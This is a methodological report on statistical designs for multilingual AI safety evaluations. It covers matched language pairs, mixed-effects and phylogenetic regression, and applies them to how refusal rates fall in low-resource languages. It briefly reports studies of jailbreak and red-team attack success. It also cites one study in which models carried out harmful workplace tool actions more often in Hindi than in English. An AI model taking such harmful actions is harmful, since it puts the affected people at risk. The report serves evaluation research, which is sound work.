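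To test a cause, the sample has to break up the usual combinations of traits. *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026), a study of small models that learn English and one other language, does this for two kinds of distance from English, one in sentence structure and one in speech sounds. It picks languages from all four combinations of near and far. A safety study could do the same with grammar and resource level:

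| | Grammar closer to English | Grammar farther from English |
|---|---|---|
| A lot of text | Dutch, Spanish | Japanese, Turkish |
| Little text | Luxembourgish, Faroese | Burmese, Sinhala |

Japanese is especially useful because it is very unlike English but has plenty of text. *Typologically-Informed Candidate Reranking for LLM-based Translation into Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes it for this reason, to check that a method designed for structurally distant languages doesn't interfere where a model already translates well.

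### Matched pairs of related languages

A stricter approach is to compare each low-resource language with a related language that has more text, so that whatever the two share cancels out. The 23-language study wasn't designed for this, but three of its language families include both a low-tier language and a higher-tier one. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate falls from the higher-tier language to its low-tier relative.

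| Family | Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | Eight high-resource languages to Sinhala | 45.4 | 28.4 | 46.1 |
| Sino-Tibetan | Chinese to Burmese | 51.8 | 37.2 | 41.8 |
| Afro-Asiatic | Arabic and Hebrew to Amharic | 71.7 | 20.8 | 68.4 |

All nine differences point the same way, but they aren't nine separate pieces of evidence, because all three models got the same prompts.

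The simplest test for matched pairs is the sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference. If resource level had no effect, three pairs would all point the same way with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than that, however large the differences are. Six pairs that all agree would give a p-value of 0.03. With nine pairs, the result would still be significant if one pointed the other way.

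A paired t-test also uses the size of the differences. For Qwen, it gives an average drop of 56 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22 to 90 and a p-value of about 0.02. But the test assumes that such differences follow a bell curve, which you can't check with only three.

These pairs are also poorly matched. None of the low-resource languages shares a script with the languages it is compared with. Burmese and Amharic put the verb at the end of the sentence, while Chinese, Arabic and Hebrew normally don't. Hindi is a closer match for Sinhala, since it belongs to the same branch of Indo-European and also puts the verb last. Refusal falls by 24.9 points from Hindi to Sinhala in Qwen, 25.7 in Gemma and 26.1 in Llama. In Qwen and Llama, this is little more than half the drop in the table. The drop could be smaller because Hindi is more like Sinhala, or because Hindi is a medium-resource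 language, with less text than the eight high-resource ones.

### Better pairs and what limits them

A better study would use pairs that are closely related and share a script, with each pair from a different family. These six would do:

| More text | Less text | Family | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Luxembourgish | Indo-European | Latin |
| Indonesian | Minangkabau | Austronesian | Latin |
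| Turkish | Turkmen | Turkic | Latin |
| Finnish | Karelian | Uralic | Latin |
| Swahili | Chichewa | Niger-Congo | Latin |
| Amharic | Tigrinya | Afro-Asiatic | Ethiopic |

Some of the material already exists. Akinode and colleagues tested both Swahili, which had the strongest refusals of their African languages, and Chichewa, which is in their lowest resource tier. IndoSafety, a benchmark that Aziz and colleagues used for a further check, has prompts in Indonesian and Minangkabau that native speakers wrote or corrected. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) includes harmful prompts in Belarusian and Tajik, from the same English collections as PolyRefuse. Belarusian would pair well with Russian, since both use Cyrillic. Tajik is very close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic, so that pair would mix the effects of script and resource level.

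The choice of model matters too. Qwen2.5-7B refuses so rarely in Amharic that its refusal rate could hardly fall further in Tigrinya. To test that pair, researchers would need a model that refuses often in Amharic.

Comparing close relatives can understate how much a shortage of text matters for other languages. A model can probably understand a good deal of Luxembourgish because of its training in German, so a shortage of Luxembourgish text may have little effect. Khmer has no close relative with plenty of text. If refusal fell by only 10 points from German to Luxembourgish, we couldn't conclude that a shortage of text lowers refusal in Khmer by only 10 points. Matched pairs estimate the effect of scarce text for languages with a better-resourced relative, which many low-resource languages lack.

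The supply of translators and graders often limits which languages a study can include. The study needs native speakers of each language who are willing to read harmful requests, and they may be hard to find for Karelian. With Ploeger and colleagues' framework, you can account for this by first listing the languages you could test and choosing only from those. They did this for a collection of grammatically annotated texts, using its list of languages that people had offered to work on. Only 17 of the new languages on the list were in Grambank, and MaxSum picked Seri, a language of Mexico with no known relatives.

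Missing data on grammar narrows the choice further. FLORES-200, a widely used set of translated sentences, covers 195 languages by the paper's count, but only 105 had usable data in Grambank. For two smaller benchmarks, seven out of 11 languages did. Leaving out poorly documented languages makes the distances more reliable, but it also removes languages that are likely to have little text.

Some combinations of grammar and amount of online text don't exist. In a polysynthetic language such as Tariana, a single long word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. No polysynthetic language has nearly as much text online as Japanese or Turkish. Researchers could compare polysynthetic languages with others that have equally little text, but they couldn't find out from existing languages whether this kind of grammar would still matter if a model had plenty of text to learn from.

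## Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model accounts for relatedness between languages in the analysis, whereas matched pairs account for it through the choice of languages. The model can therefore use every language in a study, including those with no good match. It can also account for the use of the same prompts and models in every language. It is called "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, such as the effect of resource level, with random effects, which are the deviations of individual prompts, models or languages from the average.

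### A model of refusal

Each answer is either a refusal or not, so the model predicts the log-odds of refusal, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of refusal. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. They have no upper or lower limit, and every value converts to a probability between 0% and 100%, so the model can't predict a refusal rate of 110%, as a regression on percentages could. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 90% only to 96%.

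A reasonable model for a multilingual safety test is

log-odds of refusal = a + b × resource level + c × typological distance + prompt + model + language + family + model-by-language

The numbers a, b and c are the fixed effects. Typological distance here means distance from English. The other five terms are random effects:

| Random effect | Meaning of a positive value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Models refuse this request more often than others, in every language |
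| Model | This model refuses more often than others, in every language |
| Language | Models refuse more often in this language than its resource level and distance predict |
| Family | The same, for all the languages of a family |
| Model-by-language | This model refuses more often in this language than all the other terms predict |

Llama-3.1-8B's low refusal rate in Japanese, for example, would show up mostly as a negative model-by-language effect, because Qwen and Gemma have much higher refusal rates in Japanese.

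The software assumes that the 572 prompt effects come from a normal distribution centered on zero and estimates the standard deviation of that distribution, rather than a separate coefficient for each prompt. It does the same for each of the other random effects. This works poorly with very few groups. The 23-language study by Aziz and colleagues has only three models, so it would be better to give each model its own fixed coefficient.

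Prompts, models and languages are crossed, because every model gets every prompt in every language. Languages are nested in families, because each language belongs to only one. Separating a family's effect from a language's requires families with several languages. Thai is the only Kra-Dai language in the 23-language study, so the data can't show whether an unusual result for Thai is specific to Thai or shared by other Kra-Dai languages.

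The family term also treats all members of a family as equally close. Phylogenetic regression replaces it with a family tree.

### Partial pooling

Suppose that languages with a certain resource level average a refusal rate of 60%, and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. A test then finds a rate of 30% in one of them. You could take the 30% at face value (no pooling) or ignore it and assume 60% (complete pooling). A mixed-effects model does something in between, called partial pooling, and gives the language's own result a weight of

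between-language variance ÷ (between-language variance + sampling variance)

With 25 prompts, the sampling variance is 30 × 70 ÷ 25 = 84, so the weight is 100 ÷ 184, or 0.54.

| Prompts | Observed rate | Weight of the observed rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30% | 0.54 | 44% |
| 572 | 30% | 0.96 | 31% |

(A logistic model does this with log-odds, but the idea is the same.)

Partial pooling matters a lot for small tests. In Faruna's LSR benchmark, Gemini refused about 8, 7, 6 and 5 of 14 requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The variance of those four rates is 85 squared percentage points, but with 14 requests per language, chance alone would produce about 173. The estimated variance between languages is therefore zero, and partial pooling would move all four estimates to about 46%. This doesn't prove that Gemini is equally safe in all four languages, since four languages are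 too few to estimate a variance well.

Partial pooling is poorly suited to finding a language that is unlike the others, because it pulls that language's estimate toward the average. A company about to launch in Ethiopia should therefore look at the raw Amharic results too, and collect enough Amharic data that pooling makes little difference to the estimate.

### Random slopes

So far, b, the effect of resource level, has been the same for every AI model. A random slope lets b differ between AI models, with each model's value drawn from a bell curve centered on the average effect.

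Whether slopes differ between models depends partly on the scale. From the high to the low tier, refusal falls by 57 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Gemma, but the drops in the log-odds of the tier averages are closer, at 2.7 and 2.0. Much of the gap in percentage points arises because Gemma starts at 94.5%, where a given change in log-odds changes the percentage less.

An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared moral judgments in English and Chinese using a logistic regression with a random intercept for each AI model but no random slopes. The story's language had almost no average effect, because some models were more lenient with Chinese stories and others were harsher. A random slope for story language would have estimated how much its effect varies between models, which is probably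 the more interesting result.

The slope for resource level can vary by prompt or model, because researchers test each one in languages with different amounts of text, but it can't vary by language, because each language has only one resource level.

### How precise the effect of resource level can be

That is also why the number of answers has so little to do with the precision of b. If one unit of resource level is one standard deviation, and resource level is unrelated to the other predictors, then with many prompts

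standard error of b ≈ √[(language variance + model-by-language variance ÷ number of models) ÷ number of languages]

The language variance here is what remains after the mixed-effects model accounts for the predictors, so better predictors reduce it. As with a tier average, adding languages helps most. Testing more AI models reduces only the second term.

If an analyst leaves out the random effect for language, the software tests resource level against the variation between answers, or between combinations of model and language, and reports a standard error that is much too small. This is the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy again. Random effects for prompts and models don't prevent it, so an analyst can use a mixed-effects model and still get the wrong standard error for every language-level predictor.

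### Multilingual GSM-Symbolic

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* is the clearest current example of the full approach, although it tests mathematics, not safety. It uses 100 templates for school word problems, in which names and numbers can vary. Native speakers corrected AI translations of the templates and adapted details such as currencies. Twenty versions of each template in each of 15 languages give 30,000 matched problems.

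The study tested 35 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven of them ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 46 variants and about 1.4 million answers. The equation is close to the one above:

log-odds of a correct answer = fixed effects + model family + model + variant + template + language + model-by-language

The fixed effects include language traits, model traits and interactions between the two. The table shows the main coefficients from the full fit. The last column shows how a change of one step would affect the accuracy of a model that gets 50% of problems right.

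| Predictor | One step | Coefficient | Standard error | From 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3.6 times as many parameters | 1.77 | 0.13 | 85% |
| Resource level | 7.3 times as many Common Crawl pages | 0.77 | 0.07 | 68% |
| Reasoning | Off to on | 0.67 | 0.09 | 66% |
| Typological distance from English | One standard deviation | −0.25 | 0.07 | 44% |
| Relative fertility | One standard deviation | −0.04 | 0.03 | 49% |

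The coefficients for resource level and distance apply to a model of average size (about 7 billion parameters) with reasoning off. The effect of resource level shrinks by 0.27 for each step in size and by 0.20 with reasoning on, so it would be about 0.31 for a model with 25 billion parameters and reasoning on. Some of this shrinkage is an artifact, because large models get nearly everything right in high-resource languages and have little room to improve. Among models that scored below 90% in English, the interaction with size fell from −0.27 to −0.19 but remained clear.

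Larger models showed no sign of being less affected by typological distance. Reasoning seemed to help slightly with distant languages, but this result didn't hold up in alternative analyses.

Adding the language traits to a mixed-effects model with size as its only predictor removed 92% of the variance between languages (89% in an appendix). With 15 languages, two meaningless language-level predictors would remove only about 14% on average, so the traits do explain differences between languages. But they removed only 23% of the model-by-language variance (20% in the appendix). With the traits included, the remaining standard deviation was 0.25 between languages and 0.58 between combinations of model and language. The traits predict well which languages are hard for models in general, but not which model will do badly in which language.

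The researchers also left out each language in turn and predicted its scores from the others. The average error was 3.2 points for a language's mean score and 6.0 points for a particular model's score in that language. Assuming a model would match its average in the other languages gave an error of about 10 points. Testing ten templates in the left-out language cut the 6.0-point error to 4.2, but testing only one raised it to 8.4. One of the largest misses was Apertus-70B in English, which scored 23% against a predicted 75%.

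### How far its language effects can be trusted

With 15 languages and 46 variants, the formula for the standard error gives √[(0.25² + 0.58² ÷ 46) ÷ 15], or about 0.07, which matches the reported standard errors for resource level and distance. Leaving out the language effect would have counted the 690 combinations of model and language as separate observations and given a standard error of about 0.02.

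The p-values are still somewhat too small. The study reports p = 0.0006 for typological distance, from a test that assumes a large sample. But it has only 15 languages to estimate this coefficient from, and the intercept and two language-level effects use up three degrees of freedom. A t-test with the remaining 12 gives a p-value of about 0.005. The fitting method also tends to underestimate the variation between languages when there are few of them, and correcting for that as well raises the p-value to about 0.01. The effect of resource level is so large that these corrections don't matter for it.

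A bigger problem is that the equation treats related languages as independent. Its "family" term groups models, such as the Qwen3 models, rather than languages. This keeps a developer with many models from counting as many independent observations, but no term does the same for languages, even though 11 of the 15 are Indo-European. The other four are Arabic, Chinese, Estonian and Japanese.

Relatedness between languages affects the estimates for the two main language traits differently. The researchers deliberately included five Germanic languages with very different amounts of text, from Icelandic to English. Whatever those five have in common cancels out when you compare them, so relatedness does little harm to the estimate for resource level and may even make it more precise than reported. Typological distance varies mostly between branches, since all the Germanic languages are fairly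 close to English. If languages in the same branch had identical errors, the study would have about eight independent observations of distance instead of 15. The standard error would then be about 0.10 and the p-value about 0.05. The effective number of observations is probably between eight and 15, so the effect of distance is likely but not certain.

It also isn't clear that grammar causes the effect. Distance and fertility correlate at 0.8, and the model includes fertility only as a deviation from each language's average. The distance coefficient therefore includes any harm from splitting distant languages into more tokens.

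Script doesn't explain the distance effect, because adding it to the regression changed the distance coefficient only from −0.29 to −0.28. But script may still have an effect of its own. Its coefficient was −0.03 (p = 0.90), which implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.4. Script could therefore raise or lower the score of a model at 50% by 10 points, and the study would not have detected it.

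The main equation assumes that a template is equally hard in every language. When the researchers dropped this assumption by adding a template-by-language effect, the new effect had a standard deviation of 0.92, larger than that of the model-by-language effect. This could happen if a problem is badly translated or is harder to follow in one language. The conclusions about language traits barely changed, and standard errors rose by 5%. In a safety test with fewer prompts or rougher translations, leaving this term out could affect the conclusions more.

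These coefficients shouldn't be used to predict refusal rates, because poor comprehension nearly always lowers a math score but can raise or lower a refusal rate. The sample also has no language native to sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Americas, so a prediction for Yoruba or Khmer would be an extrapolation even for math scores.

### Too few families

Fifteen languages from five families are hardly enough to estimate a random effect for language family, which would otherwise be an obvious improvement. Even if a study measured each family's average perfectly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between families would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five families, and from about 0.7 to 2 times with the eight families of the 23-language study. Software often estimates this standard deviation at exactly zero, and the analysis then treats families as if they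 didn't matter.

Small-sample corrections, such as the Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger methods, widen the intervals for the fixed effects. The standard versions are for linear models, so an analyst could apply them to one log-odds value per language instead of to individual answers. The corrected intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but the corrections add no information about the language families.

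Bayesian models add information through a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before we see the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework for such models from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives each spread a half-normal prior, the right-hand half of a bell curve centered on zero. This prior rules out negative spreads and treats very large ones as unlikely. The model then produces a range of plausible spreads instead of a single estimate.

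The prior can strongly influence the results when there are few groups. In one of their examples, the half-normal prior for the spread between domains, such as coding and reasoning, has a scale of 0.1, which puts a 95% probability on a spread below 0.2 log-odds. If someone used that prior to analyze Qwen's refusal rates in the six low-resource languages, it would pull the estimated spread well below the observed one. The log-odds of refusal in those languages have a standard deviation of about 1.0, mainly because of Amharic. With their mean held fixed, the most likely spread would be about 0.45 under this prior and about 0.9 under one with a scale of 1. The prior with a scale of 0.1 would make standard errors for language-level predictors about half as large as they should be.

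Luettgau and colleagues didn't propose that prior for languages, and they recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model. Reporting the results under several priors would also be sensible. If the conclusion depends on the choice of prior, the study has too few families to support it.

### Slopes within and between families

A random effect for language family assumes that the families' deviations are unrelated to resource level, which could easily be false. Suppose safety training in English carries over to other Indo-European languages. This would raise refusal rates in those languages, which also tend to have a lot of text. The mixed-effects model would then attribute part of the family's advantage to resource level.

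The remedy is to split resource level into two predictors:

log-odds of refusal = a + b₁ × (resource level − family average) + b₂ × family average + the other terms

The within-family slope, b₁, compares languages only with others in the same family, so a family's general advantage can't affect it. The between-family slope, b₂, compares family averages, which include that advantage. If b₂ is much larger than b₁, something other than resource level probably differs between families.

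You can try a simple version on Qwen's refusal rates in the 23-language study by scoring the low, medium and high tiers as 0, 1 and 2, and using percentages instead of log-odds.

| Comparison | Rise in refusal per tier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within families | 26 points | 17 to 36 |
| Between families | 27 points | 12 to 42 |

The two slopes are almost the same, so there is no sign that differences between families inflate the effect of resource level. But the intervals are wide enough to be consistent with a substantial difference. Scoring the tiers this way also treats the two steps as equal, when the lower one is much larger.

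The within-family slope is usually better for a causal claim, but only the three families that include more than one tier contribute to it. It also doesn't remove confounders that differ among related languages, such as translation quality. Errors in measuring resource level can distort it more, because related languages often differ less in resource level than unrelated ones do, so the errors make up a larger share of the differences.

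The relative fertility in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* applies the same idea one level down, within languages instead of within families.

### When slopes don't converge

Models with many random slopes often fail to converge, which means the software can't find a stable set of estimates. Analysts then usually remove slopes until the model converges.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found the internal signal that a language model uses for a grammatical feature, such as singular or plural, in one language, and tested whether changing the same signal worked in another. They had four language models and up to 13 languages per construction. Their mixed-effects model began with all the random slopes that the design allowed, but ended with only random intercepts for the language model,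 the training language and the test language.

The main finding is that the signals transfer less well between languages that are typologically further apart. The coefficient for distance was negative in all nine regressions, from −0.32 to −1.04, so the finding may well hold under a stricter analysis. The evidence that distance matters more in larger models is much weaker.

The coefficient for model size reached 0.55 in the regressions but was never significant, because the random intercepts for models meant that it was tested against the differences between four models. The interaction between size and distance was significant with a coefficient as small as −0.08. Without a random slope for distance, the regressions tested this interaction against the variation between pairs of languages, of which there are many. But the interaction is also estimated from four models, two with 1 to 1.3 billion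 parameters and two with 3 to 3.4 billion. If the effect of distance differs between models for any other reason, such as their training data, the two small models can easily differ from the two larger ones by chance.

It is safer to keep the random slope for any predictor whose p-value you plan to report, and to simplify other parts of the model first, such as the correlations between intercepts and slopes. A Bayesian model with sensible priors will often fit where standard software fails. With four AI models, you could also estimate the effect of distance separately for each and compare the estimates. Failure to converge shows only that the data are insufficient to estimate the slopes, not that the slopes are all the same.

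### Pairs of languages

Studies of transfer have a further complication, because each observation is a pair of languages. With 23 languages there are 253 pairs, but they aren't 253 independent observations. If a model handles Amharic strangely, all 22 pairs that include Amharic will be affected.

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, had 3,240 pairs from 81 languages. They measured how differently two multilingual models organize the same 196 basic concepts in each pair of languages, and used a multiple-membership model to explain the differences:

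difference between languages i and j = a + b × geographic distance + c × genealogical distance + ½(uᵢ + uⱼ)

Here uᵢ and uⱼ are the random effects of the two languages. A language with an effect of 0.04 adds 0.02 to each of its 80 pairs. The model can then attribute those 80 large differences to that one language, instead of counting them as 80 pieces of evidence about distance.

The more distantly related two languages were, the more their concepts differed. For all four kinds of concept and in both models, the measure of difference, which averaged about 0.9, rose by 0.016 to 0.026 per standard deviation of genealogical distance. Geographic distance mattered consistently only for social and cultural concepts. Genealogical distance was calculated from the similarity of basic words, so it also reflects borrowing.

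The multiple-membership model still treats the errors for Spanish–Korean and Italian–Japanese as independent because the pairs have no language in common, although Spanish is related to Italian. Wang, Qin and Liu also mention that they left out any pair-specific effect, even though each pair appears once for every kind of concept. As a result, their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

When direction matters, as in training a safety classifier in one language and testing it in another, each language needs two effects, one as the source and one as the target. A classifier trained on poor Amharic data would do badly in every test language, while one trained in English might fail only when tested in Amharic. Boguraev and colleagues used separate effects for training and test languages.

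### Use in safety evaluations

Several recent safety evaluations use mixed-effects models, but mainly to account for variation between prompts and raters. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), the variance in the log-odds of a successful attack was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants. If an average prompt succeeded 50% of the time, prompts one standard deviation above and below it would succeed 87% and 13% of the time. With differences that large, an analysis that doesn't account for variation between prompts will badly understate its error.

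*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a multilingual study of jailbreaks, has crossed random effects for 363 prompts and 18 raters but treats language as fixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which measures refusal in English and five Indic languages, also treats language as fixed. It uses generalized estimating equations, which adjust the standard errors for repeated answers to the same prompt without estimating how much the prompts vary. Both methods are fine for comparing the languages tested, and six languages would be too few to estimate a useful random effect for language. But because both studies treat language as fixed, their p-values can't support claims about Indic or low-resource languages in general.

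*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 30 models carried out harmful workplace requests with software tools in five languages, and counted each model as one observation. With a system prompt that stressed ethics, 14 models took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, four did so less often and 12 were tied (p = 0.006 after correction). This is good evidence that other models would also tend to do worse on the Hindi version of the test, but it can't show whether the cause is Hindi itself, the translations or the amount of Hindi training text. The 30 models also come from only nine providers, so the observations may not be independent.

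Government institutes have started to promote these methods. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, applies mixed-effects models to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, one of them multilingual. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. NIST found that mixed-effects models often gave narrower intervals for accuracy on all similar questions than simple averages did, though they require more assumptions.

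The HiBayES framework could handle languages with little change. Its second example nests subdomains in domains and domains in models, and you could replace the subdomains with languages and the domains with language families. A follow-up paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that the framework's estimates of the effect of reasoning were about four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. It notes that hierarchical models remain largely absent from AI evaluation.

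In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues suggest concluding that two models perform equally well if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This would be risky in a multilingual test, because intervals are wide when there are few languages, and a wide interval can easily contain a narrow one. If a model's refusal rate were between 80% and 90% in high-resource languages and between 40% and 95% in low-resource ones, someone following this rule would call the rates equal, although the gap could be as large as 50 points. It would be better to decide in advance how large a gap matters, say 5 points, and call the rates equal only if the whole interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5 points.

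## Phylogenetic and spatial regression

A random effect for language family treats Spanish as equally close to Greek and Portuguese. It also does not account for the age of families. According to Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, the Mongolic languages began to diverge 700 to 800 years ago, and the Afro-Asiatic languages more than 10,000 years ago.

Phylogenetic regression uses a family tree instead of a label. Biologists developed it to compare species, which have the same problem. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022), linguists had for four decades discarded most of their languages to get a sample that suited standard statistics, whereas biologists changed the statistics so that they could keep their data.

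### From a tree to a covariance matrix

A Brownian motion model assumes that a language trait drifts at random over time, with no preferred value. Two languages share only the changes that happened before they split, so the covariance between their trait values is proportional to the length of the path they share from the root of the tree.

Take an imaginary tree that is 1 unit long from the root to the present. Greek splits off after 0.3 units, and Spanish and Portuguese separate after 0.8. The covariance matrix is then

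| | Spanish | Portuguese | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Portuguese | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Greek | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Korean, which belongs to another family, would have a covariance of 0 with all three.

Real traits rarely follow a tree this closely. Pagel's λ, a number between 0 and 1, weakens the tree's influence:

V = λ × (tree matrix) + (1 − λ) × (identity matrix)

The identity matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With λ = 1 the tree applies in full, and with λ = 0 the languages are independent.

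The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which Jäger uses, is a different way to weaken it. He calls it a "random walk on a leash", because the trait drifts but something keeps pulling it back toward a typical value. Old similarities therefore fade, and the covariance of two languages is

σ² ÷ (2α) × e^(−αt)

Here σ measures the drift, α is the strength of the pull, and t is the length of the path from one language up to the common ancestor and down to the other. In the imaginary tree, t is 0.4 between Spanish and Portuguese and 1.4 between either of them and Greek. These are the correlations under each assumption:

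| Assumption | Spanish and Portuguese | Spanish and Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Random drift | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Pagel's λ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck, α = 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck, α = 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Pagel's λ shrinks all correlations by the same factor, whereas a strong Ornstein-Uhlenbeck pull leaves some correlation between close relatives and almost none between distant ones.

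### Generalized least squares

Once you have a covariance matrix V for the errors, generalized least squares estimates the coefficients:

estimate = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y

variance of the estimate = σ²(XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹

y is the list of refusal rates, and X has a column of ones for the intercept and a column for each predictor. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, V⁻¹ is the inverse of V, and σ² is now the variance of a single language's error. If V is the identity matrix, the formula gives ordinary regression.

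The simplest case is an average, for which X is just the column of ones. Each language's weight is then proportional to the sum of its row in V⁻¹:

| | Spanish | Portuguese | Greek | Row sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.809 | −2.191 | −0.185 | 0.43 | 27% |
| Portuguese | −2.191 | 2.809 | −0.185 | 0.43 | 27% |
| Greek | −0.185 | −0.185 | 1.111 | 0.74 | 46% |

The row sums add up to 1.6, the effective number of languages. A family label would have weighted all three languages equally.

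Now suppose that Spanish, Portuguese and Greek have resource levels of 2, 1 and 0, and refusal rates of 86%, 80% and 60%. How much does refusal rise per step? These languages offer two comparisons with unrelated errors:

- Spanish is one step above Portuguese and 6 points higher. With σ² = 1, the variance of this estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4.
- Spanish and Portuguese together average 83%, at a resource level of 1.5. That is 23 points above Greek, or 15.3 per step. The variance is (0.9 + 1 − 0.6) ÷ 1.5² = 0.58.

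Generalized least squares weights each comparison by the inverse of its variance. This gives the first comparison 59% of the weight and produces a slope of 9.8 points per step. Ordinary regression assumes variances of 2 and 0.67, so it gives the first comparison only 25% of the weight and produces a slope of 13.0. With λ = 0.5, the slope is 12.1.

Phylogenetic regression therefore relies more on comparisons between closely related languages, as a matched-pairs study does, but it can also use the other languages.

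### Where language trees come from

Historical linguists have drawn family trees of languages for two centuries, but Jäger notes that these trees have no branch lengths and often leave the order of splits open. Newer trees are built from lists of basic words. Experts usually mark which words descend from the same ancestral word, as English "mother" and its Hindi equivalent do. A program then finds the tree that best explains how these related words are distributed across languages. This method is slow, and it can't connect different families, because by definition languages in different families have no words shown to share an ancestor.

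Jäger built his own tree without relying on experts. A program lines up the words for each of 105 basic concepts sound by sound, across all languages, and records which sounds appear in which position. For example, the word for "louse" has a "k" in one position in Even, a language of Siberia, where its relative Nanai has a "t". Thousands of such differences determine the tree. It covers 3,399 languages, which belong to 311 families according to *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026).

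The tree is good but far from perfect. Of the 84 established families with at least four languages in the tree, 59 form a single branch. In the part Jäger used for one case study, Afro-Asiatic is split into seven groups and Atlantic-Congo, the family of Yoruba and Swahili, into five. Armenian falls outside Indo-European, and Greek appears next to Germanic. Branch lengths reflect how much vocabulary changed, which is only loosely related to time.

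Jäger (2026), in *Beyond cognacy*, compared this method with two others on 974 languages. He counted how often each tree disagreed with the experts' classification about which languages in a set of four belong together. The rate was 3.6% for his method and 19.4% for trees from expert-marked words, partly because expert-marked words contain no information about links between families. Within 15 large families, however, his method averaged 19.0%, against 22.4% for expert-marked words. Phylogenetic regression relies heavily on the order of splits within families, so the within-family rate matters more here than the low overall rate.

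### Jäger's two case studies

In *Computational Typology*, Jäger tests two claims about human languages, first assuming the languages are independent, then including family effects, and finally including both family effects and the phylogenetic tree.

One claim, from Hay and Bauer in 2007, is that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. The other, a universal proposed by Joseph Greenberg, is that languages that use only suffixes have postpositions and languages that use only prefixes have prepositions. Jäger tests a looser version of this universal. The share of languages with prepositions rises from 21% among strongly suffixing languages to 92% among strongly prefixing ones.

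The table shows the estimated correlations with their 95% credible intervals. If the model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true correlation.

| | Speakers and sounds (1,182 languages) | Affixes and adpositions (422 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages independent | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.44) | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.99) |
| Family effects: between families | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.73) | 0.71 (0.49 to 0.86) |
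| Family effects: within families | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) |
| Tree: between families | 0.58 (0.34 to 0.78) | 0.73 (0.46 to 0.92) |
| Tree: changes along branches | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) |

The correlation between a language's number of speakers and its number of sounds exists only between families. Languages with few speakers and few sounds are concentrated in Oceania, Australia and the Americas, and Jäger attributes the correlation to geography and historical accident. The correlation between affixes and adpositions appears both between and within families. Family effects alone left the within-family correlation almost completely uncertain, so the phylogenetic tree was needed to detect it.

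Jäger says that the lack of correlation within language families essentially excludes a direct causal link between a language's number of speakers and its number of sounds. That seems too strong. A population can grow tenfold in a few centuries, so today's number of speakers may differ greatly from the number when the language gained or lost sounds, and a real effect could be undetectable in these data.

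The tree clearly improved the fit. Jäger scored each model by the sum of the log probabilities it gave to the correct values for each language when that language was left out of the data. The model with the tree scored higher than the one with family effects by 59 for affixes (standard error 8) and by 207 for speakers and sounds (standard error 25). Family effects had already improved the score over independence by much more. These results show that word structure, sounds and populations follow the tree, but we can't assume that refusals do.

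Jäger also prefers to model both variables jointly. Phylogenetic regression models only the outcome along the tree and takes the predictor as given. He considers this suitable for experiments but not for observational data, so his models let both variables change along the branches and estimate the correlation between their changes. This separates the two levels in the table.

Ordinary phylogenetic regression is easier to defend for refusals. Refusal rates don't affect how much text a language has, and regression works on observational data as long as the errors are unrelated to the predictors. The joint model for speakers and sounds also has ten parameters besides the effects of individual families, which is too many for 23 languages. Splitting resource level into a family average and a deviation from it gives much of the same information with a simpler model.

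### Adding geography

A tree can't represent contact. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker (2022), in *Statistical bias control in typology*, add a Gaussian process, which makes the errors of nearby languages similar:

covariance = s² × e^(−d² ÷ 2r²)

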